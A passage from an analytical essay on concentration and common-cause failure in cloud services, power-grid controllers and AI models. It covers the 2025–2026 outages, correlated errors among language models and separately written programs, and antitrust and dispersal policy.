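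The three copies had separate power and buildings, but they all wrote to one list, which made them a single failure domain. Perrow had warned that back-up equipment adds parts that can interact, and here an interaction between two back-ups caused the failure.

Engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours, but the disruption lasted for more than fourteen. While the database was down, the system that manages AWS's rentable servers lost contact with many of them. It then tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts expired before they could finish. AWS had no established procedure for this. Later that morning, automatic health checks worsened the disruption by removing working equipment from service.

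The outage mostly stayed within the region. Servers already running kept running, and customers with copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. But Redshift, an AWS service for analysing data, looked up some users' permissions in Virginia wherever they were, so those users could not run queries in any region for about an hour and a half.

Azure Front Door had two failures that month. In the first, on 9 October, Microsoft's protection system correctly blocked some faulty settings, but engineers bypassed it during a manual clean-up. Tiwari and colleagues put the effect on availability at about 6 per cent in Europe and 16 per cent in Africa.

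On 29 October another set of faulty settings passed every health check, because servers crashed only later, when they cleared old data from memory. By then the settings had reached every site and replaced the "last known good" copy that Microsoft kept for emergencies. Every application on the service had problems, and the outage lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*. Reloading hundreds of thousands of customers' settings took about half of that time.

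Afterwards Microsoft made the servers finish all the processing before reporting that an update had worked. It slowed the release of settings from at most ten minutes to about 45, and planned to divide the service into small cells by June 2026. Each server also gets a separate process, the "Food Taster", that loads new settings first and handles no customer traffic, so a crash there does no harm. But the slower release means that a customer under attack may wait 45 minutes for a new blocking rule. Microsoft said it would move back towards the old speed once the other safeguards were working.

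Staging can also lapse by accident. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that a temporary restriction had paused updates to network gateways. When the restriction expired on 30 September 2026, many updates resumed at nearly the same time, and the restarting gateways overwhelmed the service that supplies their settings. The resulting failures affected 33 regions over almost six hours. Some gateways lost all their connections, but after about 30 minutes they went back to locally stored settings and recovered, well before engineers repaired the central service.

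Limiting how much one automated action can change would help against several of these failures. In February 2026 a clean-up program at the internet company Cloudflare read an empty value as an instruction to remove everything. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, a quarter of those in the service, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*. If the program had needed a person's approval to go beyond 1 per cent of the blocks, it would have stopped at about 44. AWS is adding a similar limit to the health checks that removed working equipment in Virginia.

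### Drones and power cuts

In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. Haranas writes that further drone activity disrupted sites in the region weeks later, and that customers had to move their work to other AWS data centres.

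The damage stayed in the Gulf, so dispersal worked here as Perrow wanted. But most of the protection came from having data centres in other parts of the world. Separate zones in one region protect against accidents, which rarely strike two places in the same week. An enemy with enough drones can hit several zones and, as in this case, two neighbouring countries. A bank that must keep its data inside the country may also have nowhere to move it.

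The power failure at one of Google's London zones on 20 October 2026 is a better test of zones. According to Google Cloud (2026), the building had two main grid supplies, a standby supply, diesel generators, and batteries to supply power while the generators started. One main supply was disconnected for repairs when an underground cable fault cut off the other at 6:53 a.m.

The controller failed to start the generators because its sensor was on the grid side of the open switch and still detected voltage on the disconnected supply. A standby controller ran identical logic and used the same sensors, so it also failed to start them. Staff tried to switch to the standby supply remotely, but the control system blocked them because of the same reading. The batteries ran out at about seven o'clock, before staff could finish the transfer another way.

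Power returned to the computers after about 80 minutes, but most services did not recover until 13:08, just over six hours after the failure began. Storage devices had lost power abruptly, and engineers needed to check them before restoring customers' access.

The power failure stayed in one of the region's three zones, but some of its effects spread to the others. Work moved so suddenly to the other two zones that they ran short of capacity. Some software in those zones also depended on components in the zone that had lost power. Some databases that were supposed to switch zones automatically took up to 95 minutes to begin switching. Euronews reported disruption at British banks in *Power outage hits Google Cloud services disrupting UK banks* (2026), and Haranas lists HSBC, Lloyds, Revolut and Royal Mail among the companies affected.

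Zones can contain a failure much better than this. In July 2026 a three-millisecond voltage drop led to a cooling failure in a Dutch zone. Google Cloud (2026) reported an interruption of nearly fifteen hours that affected only three specialised products in that zone.

| Event | Cause | Failure domain | Duration | What dispersal contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | Two copies of a program interfered | One address list for northern Virginia | Over 14 hours | Most of the disruption stayed in the region |
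| Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025 | Faulty settings with a delayed effect | Every site | Nearly 9 hours | Very little |
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Sites in two countries | Recurred over several weeks | The damage stayed in the Gulf |
| Google in London, October 2026 | Cable fault and a controller error | One zone, with effects in two others | About 6 hours | The loss of power stayed in one zone |
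| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Hidden defect under high load | Gateway servers worldwide | About 24 hours | Very little |

Five cases are too few for statistics, and only serious failures get reports like these. Still, putting sites far apart protected well against bombs and broken cables, but hardly at all against failures caused by software or settings that had already reached every site.

### Would smaller systems fail less often?

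None of this proves that companies would be better off running their own computers. Kerravala lists six large outages between 12 and 17 November 2026, some of which did not involve public clouds. A bug in JPMorgan Chase's own hardware systems stopped customers from logging in or moving money for much of a day. A list like this also over-represents large organisations, because the failure of a dentist's server is rarely reported.

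Good measurements of reliability are hard to find. In 2008 Google said its email service was unavailable for 10 to 15 minutes a month. It compared this with an estimate by the research firm Radicati that companies running their own email lost 30 to 60 minutes a month to unplanned failures, plus time for maintenance. The comparison is old, and Google was trying to sell the service. But a specialist with staff on duty all night plausibly has less downtime than a small company with one technician.

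Microsoft's outage alone averages two hours a month when spread over a year, which is worse than Radicati's figure for companies running their own email. Spread over four years, it averages 30 minutes a month. Whether the cloud has less downtime on average therefore depends on how often such outages happen, and there have been too few to know.

The average also doesn't show how many customers lose service at the same time. If 10,000 companies run their own servers, and each company's servers are down for nine hours a year at random times, about ten companies are down at any moment. If they all move to one cloud service that is down for three hours a year, each company has a third of the downtime, but all 10,000 go down at once.

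The move cuts the expected loss by two-thirds if the damage simply adds up (a = 1), but roughly doubles it if the damage exponent a is 1.2. With this many customers, the two arrangements have the same expected loss when a is about 1.12, so a value slightly above 1 can be enough for the move to increase the loss.

For ordinary office email the exponent may well be close to 1, because an outage at one company does little to worsen the effects of an outage at another. But someone whose bank is offline can usually pay with another bank's card, and that fails if both banks depend on the same London zone. Similarly, hospitals that send patients to one another can't do so if the same outage affects them all. It is therefore reasonable for a small firm to rent from the largest provider, and also for a regulator to worry when every bank does.

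A customer can protect itself against a provider's failure by using two providers. It needs about twice the capacity if either one has to be able to handle the full load, and it has to maintain two versions of its system. Switching providers must also not rely on any service from the one that has failed, such as sign-in.

### Different routers on one network

On 13 November 2026, the day after Microsoft's outage began, US authorities stopped nearly all departing flights in the country. At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, the network connecting air traffic control centres became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that handle aircraft between airports. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the disruption affected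 more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days.

L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), attributes the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct data through a network. It says a recent change of one circuit from copper to fibre made the problem worse, and a flood of messages then overwhelmed the network. L3Harris had tested the equipment for years without finding the incompatibility. If this is right, more variety made the network less reliable, contrary to what Geer and his colleagues' work would suggest.

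The explanation comes from a company with an interest in the outcome, and a supplier has objected to part of it. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, quotes Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) as saying that its device on the network worked "exactly as it was configured and did not fail". HPE also says it does not make the router for which L3Harris has requested a software change. HPE disputes who was at fault more than it disputes the incompatibility, but a full public investigation could still lead to a different explanation.

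If L3Harris is right, the result depends on how the different machines were connected. Variety protects a service when either of two systems can do the whole job and the two interact little. The two types of router had to exchange messages on one network, so each could be affected by the other's behaviour. This kind of variety also makes testing harder. With two types of equipment, engineers have one pair to test together, but with six types they have 15, even without counting different software versions.

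The FAA's network also does not seem to have been diverse by design. L3Harris had completed a little over 70 per cent of its planned move from copper to fibre, so old and new technology had to work together. Buying every router from one manufacturer would have avoided this incompatibility, but one defect could then have disabled all of them. Two separate networks with different routers would avoid both problems but cost much more, and controllers on either network would still need to receive an aircraft's route.

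### What depends on the cloud

The November outage at Microsoft did not interrupt the control of power grids. It affected services such as email, meetings, file storage, security tools and printing, according to Microsoft's incident report. Grid operators generally use computers in their own buildings to open switches and set generators' output. In North America, NERC's security standards were written with on-site computers in mind and have long discouraged utilities from moving their most important controls to a public cloud.

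Office software can still matter in an emergency. Haranas reports that Microsoft's outage affected police departments and governments, among others, and CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* mentions an airline, an airport and a telecommunications company affected by the October 2025 failure. A utility that loses email and video meetings during a storm can keep the grid running, but its staff will find it harder to organise repairs. They need another way to reach one another, preferably one that does not depend on the same provider for sign-in.

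Home inverters, batteries and car chargers are controlled through the cloud, and so is the cooling in some of Google's data centres. A utility may use a cloud service for forecasts even if its control room does not depend on one.

AI could increase this dependence, because many companies use models that run only in a provider's data centres. On 29 September 2026, Azure's AI services in central Sweden, including its OpenAI models, failed intermittently for nearly six hours. A routine update had emptied a store of frequently used data, and requests to the system behind it rose to about twenty times normal. Health checks then kept restarting servers that could not reach their database, although the database itself was working. Microsoft reports that the failure stayed in one region.

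A controller that requested new settings from such a model every five minutes would have done so about 70 times during those hours, and many requests would have failed or been answered late. These failures and delays need not be dangerous if the equipment can run without the connection, as the Polish wind and solar farms can. Operators can rehearse losing the model by disconnecting it on a quiet day.

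Switching every controller to the same back-up model is riskier than having each device fall back on local rules. If thousands of controllers switch within a minute, they may overload the back-up, just as Microsoft's redirected traffic overloaded healthy servers. Local rules avoid this because they don't need a connection.

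## Separate controllers built on similar AI models

If one faulty AI controller could stop every home battery in a region, a regulator might divide the batteries among five companies, each with its own controller. But β, the common-cause share, can stay high even if the companies have different owners and use different clouds, because their AI models may make the same mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls this "monoculture collapse" and lists it among six ways a group of AI agents can fail even if each agent is safe alone.

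### Where shared mistakes come from

Few companies train a large model from scratch. Many adapt a base model, a general-purpose model that someone else has trained, to their own task. Controllers adapted from the same base model may all inherit its faults. Models with separate origins can still resemble each other if their developers chose similar architectures (arrangements of a network's parts), because the architecture affects which patterns a network learns easily.

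In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another, called the teacher, so the new model can pick up the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) studied how well groups of models resist deliberate attack. After the models in a group had trained on the same teacher's outputs, they shared more weaknesses, and the group's resistance fell more than the individual models' resistance did. A company that buys controllers from two suppliers may not know that the models in both controllers had the same teacher.

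Models trained on the same data also have the same gaps. Suppose a dangerous combination of cold and wind occurs on one day in 1,000, and a controller handles it correctly only if its training data include such a day. A record of 1,000 days has about a 37 per cent chance of including no such day. If all five companies train on that record, that is also the chance that all five controllers have the gap. If each company trained on an independent record of the same length, the chance would be about 0.7 per cent. However, neighbouring companies have had the same weather, so their records are far from independent.

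Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that in some cases only more data can make such joint failures rare. Training several models on the same data with different random starting points helps when the error depends on the starting point, but not when the data lack the event. This favours pooling data, because a controller trained on all five independent records would have a 0.7 per cent chance of missing the event, compared with 37 per cent for one trained on a single record.

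### Measuring how often two models fail together

Suppose two controllers each make the wrong decision in 50 of 1,000 simulated emergencies, or 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 2.5 cases on average (5 per cent of 50). If both are actually wrong in 20 cases, joint errors are eight times as common as expected, and β is a little under 0.4. Accuracy scores don't show this overlap, because they would be the same whether the controllers shared two errors or all 50.

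The effect on the grid also depends on whether the two controllers err in the same direction. Their errors add up if both charge their batteries too fast, but partly cancel out if one charges too fast and the other too slowly.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guesses. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with more answer choices, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

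In the set of 71 models, two from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy mattered more than the developer did, as two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. A utility that buys the best model from each of two companies might therefore get less variety than it expects.

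These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so good models may choose the same one independently. An error in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share a mistake.

Forecasting is the most common use of AI on power grids, and one study of AI forecasts gives only very weak evidence that different models share mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, which by itself makes their errors correlate. If half the questions turn out "yes", two forecasters who pick probabilities between 0 and 1 at random will have errors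 correlated at 0.75.

### Programs written separately

Engineers asked the same question about human programmers decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method could make system failures extremely rare if the versions failed independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided from radar signals whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed together in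 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, and in two tests eight programs failed at once.

Students who had never met made the same errors. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson rejected the criticism in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

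In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models working through five coding tools, and asked each to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, 27 of those 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

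The ratio of 3.7 understates how closely the errors matched. One very poor program failed 10,469 tests, and chance overlaps between its failures and those of the other programs account for about 85 of the 115 expected joint failures. Among the programs in Pascal alone, there were 419 joint failures, when fewer than three would be expected if the programs failed independently. Nearly all the joint failures came from one set of tests that programs in all three languages failed. Where they needed the smallest circle containing three points, many programs used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

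Using a different coding tool made little difference. Among pairs of flawed programs from the same tool, 65 per cent failed on exactly the same tests, compared with 55 per cent of pairs from different tools.

Ron and colleagues still recommend the method because voting reduced failures. They formed every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But much of this gain came from outvoting the one very poor program, and discarding it would have lowered the average to 173 without any voting. Nearly a third of the groups still failed, 416 times each on average, because at least two of their three programs had the same mistake.

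### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that a rare shock could make them all fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm without any shock, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

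In their model, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm ranks the candidates either by its own judgement or with an algorithm that both can use, and hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. For example, suppose only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own ranking puts that candidate first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. For the algorithm, the figures are 70, 15 and 15 per cent.

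If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one firm gets the good candidate 85 per cent of the time. If both use their own judgement, one firm gets the good candidate 88 per cent of the time. The firm that goes first succeeds 60 per cent of the time. When it fails, it has hired a poor candidate, and the other firm, ranking separately, picks the good candidate over the remaining poor one 70 per cent of the time.

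Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. When its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets the good candidate 42.5 per cent of the time if it does too, and 40.5 per cent of the time if it relies on its own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that under fairly general conditions some algorithm has this effect, however accurate the firms' own rankings are.

The result depends on two firms wanting the same thing. Battery operators compete in a similar way for cheap electricity. If they all buy the same price forecast, they may all charge in the hour forecast to be cheapest and drive up the price. But the loss in the hiring example is only three percentage points. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in this kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

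### The defence of monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. Critics fear that if firms share a hiring algorithm, an applicant it rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, sharing an algorithm doesn't change how many people go without a job.

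They take the loss of information more seriously. Several separate algorithms together hold more information than a single algorithm of equal quality, and they are more likely to try options the single algorithm would ignore. But a single system can combine all the separate algorithms, for instance by averaging their scores. It could always copy the decisions the separate algorithms would have made, so it never has to do worse, and it may do better by using all the information in every decision.

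Hedden and Raghavan's simulations support this. Firms chose among 1,000 candidates using estimates that contained random errors. A shared system that averaged all the firms' estimates hired the best people, separate estimates did almost as well, and a single shared estimate did somewhat worse. Hedden and Raghavan concede that combining estimates may be impractical, because somebody has to build all the separate algorithms.

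Combining forecasts helps less with balancing a grid. If five companies each schedule a fifth of the batteries from their own forecasts, the error in the total is the average of their five errors. If all five used the average forecast instead, each company would be more accurate, but the total error would be the same as long as the batteries respond in proportion to the forecast.

The argument is also about the average quality of decisions, not the danger of an outage or takeover. A combined system has one program that merges its models' answers and sends out the result, however many models there are, so an attacker who controls that program controls the whole system.

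A version of the earlier example shows the trade-off. Suppose a controller fails badly with probability 0.02 a year, of which 0.015 comes from bad decisions by the model and 0.005 from outages and takeovers. Five models share 30 per cent of their bad decisions, and combining the models prevents the other 70 per cent. Outages and takeovers of separate controllers are independent. A total failure costs $5 billion, and the damage exponent is 1.5.

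| Arrangement | Expected loss a year | Yearly chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one controller | $100m | 2% |
| Five models combined in one controller | $47.5m | 0.95% |
| Five separate controllers | $57m | 0.45% |

With these numbers, Hedden and Raghavan's argument holds for the expected loss but not for the worst case, which is twice as likely with the combined system. At a damage exponent of 2, the separate controllers would also have the lower expected loss, about $38 million. But the separate controllers lose their advantage if their models share weaknesses that an attacker can exploit. If every outage or takeover hit all five controllers, the chance of losing everything would return to 0.95 per cent.

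Each battery could instead receive commands from three controllers and follow the majority itself. No central program would then combine the commands, and an attacker would have to take over two controllers to change a command. The utility would have to pay for all three controllers and for three connections to every home.

### From exam questions to valves

These studies examined language models, short programs, and theoretical models of hiring and lending, not controllers for grids or plants. They show that separately developed systems can have a high β, but not how high it is for those controllers. The Yokkaichi controller learned in a simulator of one distillation column, so it probably shares little training data with controllers elsewhere. Two such controllers could still share a learning algorithm, simulator faults, or a mistaken choice of what to reward. The evidence applies more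 directly to control rooms where language models recommend or carry out actions.

Waiting for real failures to show whether controllers fail independently would take too long. If two controllers each fail badly with probability 0.02 a year, they would fail together about once in 2,500 years if independent, and about once in 160 years if 30% of each one's failures were shared (β = 0.3). In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence between programs that must almost never fail.

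Simulated emergencies can at least reveal a high β. If two controllers each fail in 1 per cent of 10,000 simulations, they should fail together about once if their failures are independent, but about 30 times if β is 0.3. Ron and colleagues' method would work here with little change, since it needs only a record of which tests each controller failed. But the tests won't reveal failures caused by hazards that the simulator leaves out.

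### Lowering β

Perhaps the most promising way to lower β is to use controllers that work on different principles. A utility could pair a learned controller with a conventional program that calculates settings from the physics of the grid. But both could still rely on the same faulty sensor or specification. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware designers look for common failures and change the design to remove them, rather than leaving variety to chance. A utility could likewise test several pairs of controllers and choose the pair that fails together least often, even if neither controller is the most accurate available.

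Simple limits that involve no learning, such as a cap on how fast total charging may rise, are unlikely to fail for the same reason as a model. With p at 0.02 and β at 0.3, five controllers have a 0.6 per cent chance of failing together in a year. A limit that stopped nine-tenths of those shared failures would cut the chance to 0.06 per cent, the same as lowering β to 0.03 would. Limits can share faults too, as the identical settings in Virginia's data centres did. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that if five companies ask AI coding agents to write their limits, the limits may contain the same mistake.

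Staggered updates, like cloud providers' staged releases, can miss a fault that appears only in rare conditions such as severe cold. At least one controller could therefore keep the old version, with only urgent security fixes, until the new one has run through a winter. Companies that rent the same model may be unable to do this if the provider updates it for all of them on the same day.

Local fallback limits the damage from a shared failure but does not make one less likely. If a device receives wrong commands rather than none, it needs some sign of trouble, and disagreement between two controllers can provide one. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed.

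In the example of two controllers with 50 errors each and 20 in common, suppose they make the same mistake in 12 of those 20 cases. Comparing them would catch 38 of the first controller's 50 errors. The two would disagree in 68 of the 1,000 emergencies, including 30 in which the first controller was right, and local rules would take over in all 68. Unlike a train, which can wait at a red signal, a grid has to stay in balance, so the local rules must be good enough to run the batteries in an emergency.

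## Laws and market rules that would reduce concentration

A utility that buys controllers working on different principles will have higher costs than a rival that buys only the cheapest one. Most ways of reducing concentration put the first company to try them at a disadvantage, so legislatures, regulators, courts or insurers usually have to act first.

### Why companies seldom disperse on their own

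Suppose a company's costs would rise by 4 per cent if it dispersed its equipment, in an industry where profits are 5 per cent of sales. If the company disperses alone and cannot raise its prices, it loses about three-quarters of its profit. If a law makes its competitors disperse too, they can all raise prices by about 4 per cent without losing customers to one another.

Companies can find their own weak points, but, as Branscomb pointed out in Issues in Science and Technology, they cannot judge how likely an attack is without intelligence that only the government has. They also tend to treat terrorism as the government's problem. Well-run companies do try to prevent industrial accidents, which can put them out of business, but they can spend heavily on prevention and still build ever larger plants. The American Chemistry Council reported that its members had spent $2 billion on safety, but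 Perrow still expected the industry's own efforts to fall short.

Regulators have not made up for this. Most of the agencies involved, Branscomb noted, regulate competition and prices, not resilience to unlikely disasters.

### Perrow's programme and its critics

Perrow wanted antitrust action against dominant companies, stricter regulation, insurance at its real price, and campaign-finance reform. He particularly objected to federal rules that stopped states from being stricter, and wrote that federal standards had changed from a minimum for the states to a maximum.

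Unsubsidised insurance makes people pay for the risk of living in a dangerous place. If a house has a 2 per cent chance each year of $200,000 in flood damage, the fair premium is $4,000 plus the insurer's costs. An owner who pays $1,000 has much less reason to live elsewhere. In 2012 Congress voted to phase out many subsidies in the federal flood insurance programme, but homeowners protested, and in 2014 Congress reversed or slowed much of the change. Since 2021 the programme has based premiums on each property's risk, but most can rise by only 18 per cent a year. At that rate a $1,000 premium would take nine years to reach $4,000.

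Perrow thought campaign finance reform mattered most, because industries that pay for election campaigns can weaken every other reform. He wanted full public financing or serious limits on spending. The Supreme Court moved the United States the other way in 2010, when it allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on elections, provided they act independently of the candidates.

Branscomb objected that Perrow's plan needs a stronger government and a more centralised regulatory system to make industry less centralised. He thought this was politically unlikely, and added that even shrinking the targets would fail if executives had other priorities and governments did not regulate. A central regulator can also spread a mistake, as happened with Germany's uniform setting for solar panels.

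Branscomb's alternative was to rebuild trust between government and industry. Officials would share information and learn how much companies can spend and still compete, and the two sides would agree on who is responsible for what. He expected companies with global supply chains to want more resilience anyway.

Cooperation with government can improve how companies protect their existing systems, but the evidence that it leads them to reduce concentration is poor. In 2007 the US government wrote its security plan for information technology in partnership with the industry, including Microsoft. Perrow had called the dominance of Windows the main source of the internet's vulnerability, but Stockton found no proposal in the plan to reduce that dominance.

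Stockton also questioned whether electoral reform had to come first. In the summer of 2007, both houses of Congress voted to let states regulate chemical plants more strictly than the federal government, although the Bush administration and industry lobbyists opposed it. The change became law that December. Stockton suggested that Senator Frank Lautenberg won by presenting the change as a matter of national security, but wanted more research before accepting this. The Democrats had also just taken control of Congress.

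The vote shows that Congress can defeat a powerful industry under the existing electoral system. But the measure only allowed states to set stricter rules, and did not require smaller tanks. Support based on fear of attack also may not last, and the federal security programme for chemical plants lapsed in 2023.

### Moving factories away from the bomb

The United States tried to disperse its industry in the early 1950s, because much of its production was in a few large cities and the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949. In August 1951 President Truman announced a policy of placing new defence factories far enough from existing industrial areas that one bomb could not destroy both. The usual standard was about ten miles.

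The government asked local committees of officials and businesspeople to find sites and offered help to companies that built on them, but it did not order companies to move. The help included defence contracts, loans and scarce materials, but the main incentive was a tax rule that let owners of approved defence plants deduct the cost over five years instead of twenty or more. On a $10 million plant, with a tax rate of 52 per cent and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the faster deduction was worth about $1.3 million. Approval often covered only part of the cost, which reduced the benefit, and officials applied the distance rule only where they thought it feasible.

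In 1951 members of Congress from northern industrial states defeated an attempt to write industrial dispersal into law because they feared losing factories to the South. Truman's policy therefore promised that no region would grow at another's expense, and it left existing factories where they were. Even if every new plant were dispersed and new plants added 5 per cent to an industry's capacity each year, only about 22 per cent of capacity would be in dispersed plants after five years.

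Weapons then changed faster than factories could. In November 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its power, so the same damage would reach about nine times as far. If the Hiroshima bomb wrecked most buildings within a mile, a factory ten miles away now had almost no margin. Radioactive fallout could reach much farther than the blast.

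Many factories moved to the suburbs in the 1950s, but companies also wanted cheap land, new roads and space for single-storey buildings, so it is hard to say how much the policy contributed. It seems to have worked best where it paid companies to do what they already wanted. The policy exempted existing plants, and today's rules for chemical works and home inverters contain similar exemptions.

### Separate owners with the same supplier

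Present laws differ in what they change.

| Instrument | What it changes directly | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust break-up | Ownership | No authority has broken up a large cloud provider |
| Limits on chemical stocks and distances from homes | Physical size and location | In force in Europe; weaker in the United States |
| Lithuania's limits on remote access to energy devices | Who can send commands | In force above 100 kilowatts |
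| EU Data Act | The cost of leaving a cloud supplier | In force, with switching charges due to end on 12 January 2027 |
| EU financial resilience law (DORA) | Supervision of suppliers, and how banks choose them | 19 suppliers designated |
| UK critical third parties regime | Supervision of suppliers | Four suppliers designated |

Dividing ownership among more companies does not necessarily reduce the capacity that a single fault can stop. Suppose one company controls all 1,500 megawatts of home batteries in a market, and a court splits it into five companies with 300 megawatts each. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, which in this case fall from a total of 10,000 to 2,000. But if all five companies buy the same controller and update it on the same day, one bad update can still stop all 1,500 megawatts.

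The original company could instead have stayed whole and run five isolated controllers, built differently and updated in different weeks. The index would still be 10,000, but one bad update would stop only 300 megawatts. If each controller has a 2 per cent chance of failing badly each year, and β is 0.8 for the five companies but 0.3 for the single owner, the yearly chance of losing everything is 1.6 per cent after the break-up and 0.6 per cent without it. A regulator would learn more by also calculating the index for the controllers' suppliers.

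Microsoft's outage in November 2026 fit the first of these patterns, affecting organisations with no common owner. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, reports that some British hospitals rescheduled procedures, Japan's Digital Agency could not receive email, and New Zealand paused visa processing.

A single owner can keep separate units, but this does not guarantee a quick recovery. In February 2025 a storage component failed in TARGET, the euro area central banks' system for large payments and securities. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the central banks restored service by switching to a second site, but the main payment service was down for about ten hours. Staff had to check the data before resuming service.

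The way a court divides a company also affects which kinds of concentration the split reduces. In June 2000 an American judge ordered Microsoft to split into one company for Windows and another for its other software. An appeals court overturned the order a year later. If the split had gone ahead, it would have reduced Microsoft's economic power, as Perrow wanted, but the Windows monoculture would have remained.

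### The case for antitrust after the November outages

*Outage Chaos* (Mir, 2026), published on 18 November 2026 by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argued that a few cloud monopolies had made the internet fragile. Mir accepted that outages will happen but wanted no single company's outage to endanger people or disrupt the world economy. Mir wrote that losing a vital service by mistake can do as much harm as a government-ordered internet shutdown, and proposed combining effective antitrust laws with interoperability requirements, which oblige companies to make their services work with competitors'.

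In *I told you so*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) blamed the state of antitrust law, arguing that lawyers changed the rules until nobody could prove that a monopoly was illegal, and that even successful cases ended in meaningless penalties. The first claim is overstated, since American courts found in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegally monopolised internet search and parts of online advertising. But the judge in the search case refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, which gives some support to his complaint about penalties.

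In July 2025 an inquiry by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Amazon and Microsoft each held 30 to 40 per cent of the cloud computing market, and recommended considering special rules for both. The companies rejected its conclusions and described the market as highly competitive. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether their cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, and aimed to finish in about twelve months. If the Act applied, the companies would first have to follow rules of conduct, and could be broken up only after repeated violations.

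The best argument against the EFF is probably that a large provider may be safer than the companies that would replace it. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank thinks large providers may have privileged access to the most advanced AI models, and the expertise to defend their customers with them. But the ECB also warned that relying on these providers creates single points of failure.

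As with any split target, the effect of splitting a provider depends on the damage exponent and on how much less reliable the smaller companies would be. At an exponent of 1.2, replacing one provider with four independent ones would lower the expected loss only if each failed less than about 1.3 times as often as the original. Nobody has measured either quantity well enough to show whether splitting a cloud provider would lower the expected loss.

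The EFF's list of recent failures also includes banks, courts and airlines. Breaking up cloud companies would not have prevented failures like JPMorgan Chase's, which began in the bank's own systems.

### Making it easier to leave

The British inquiry found that fewer than 1 per cent of cloud customers changed provider each year. Moving data out cost money, and companies had built their software around one provider's services. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires providers to help customers leave, normally within a 30-day transition after up to two months' notice. Providers may charge only what the move costs them until January 2027, when a ban on switching charges takes effect. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dropped their data charges for departing customers in early 2024, after the law was adopted. The law may therefore have lowered prices before it applied,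 but this is not evidence that customers have spread out among suppliers.

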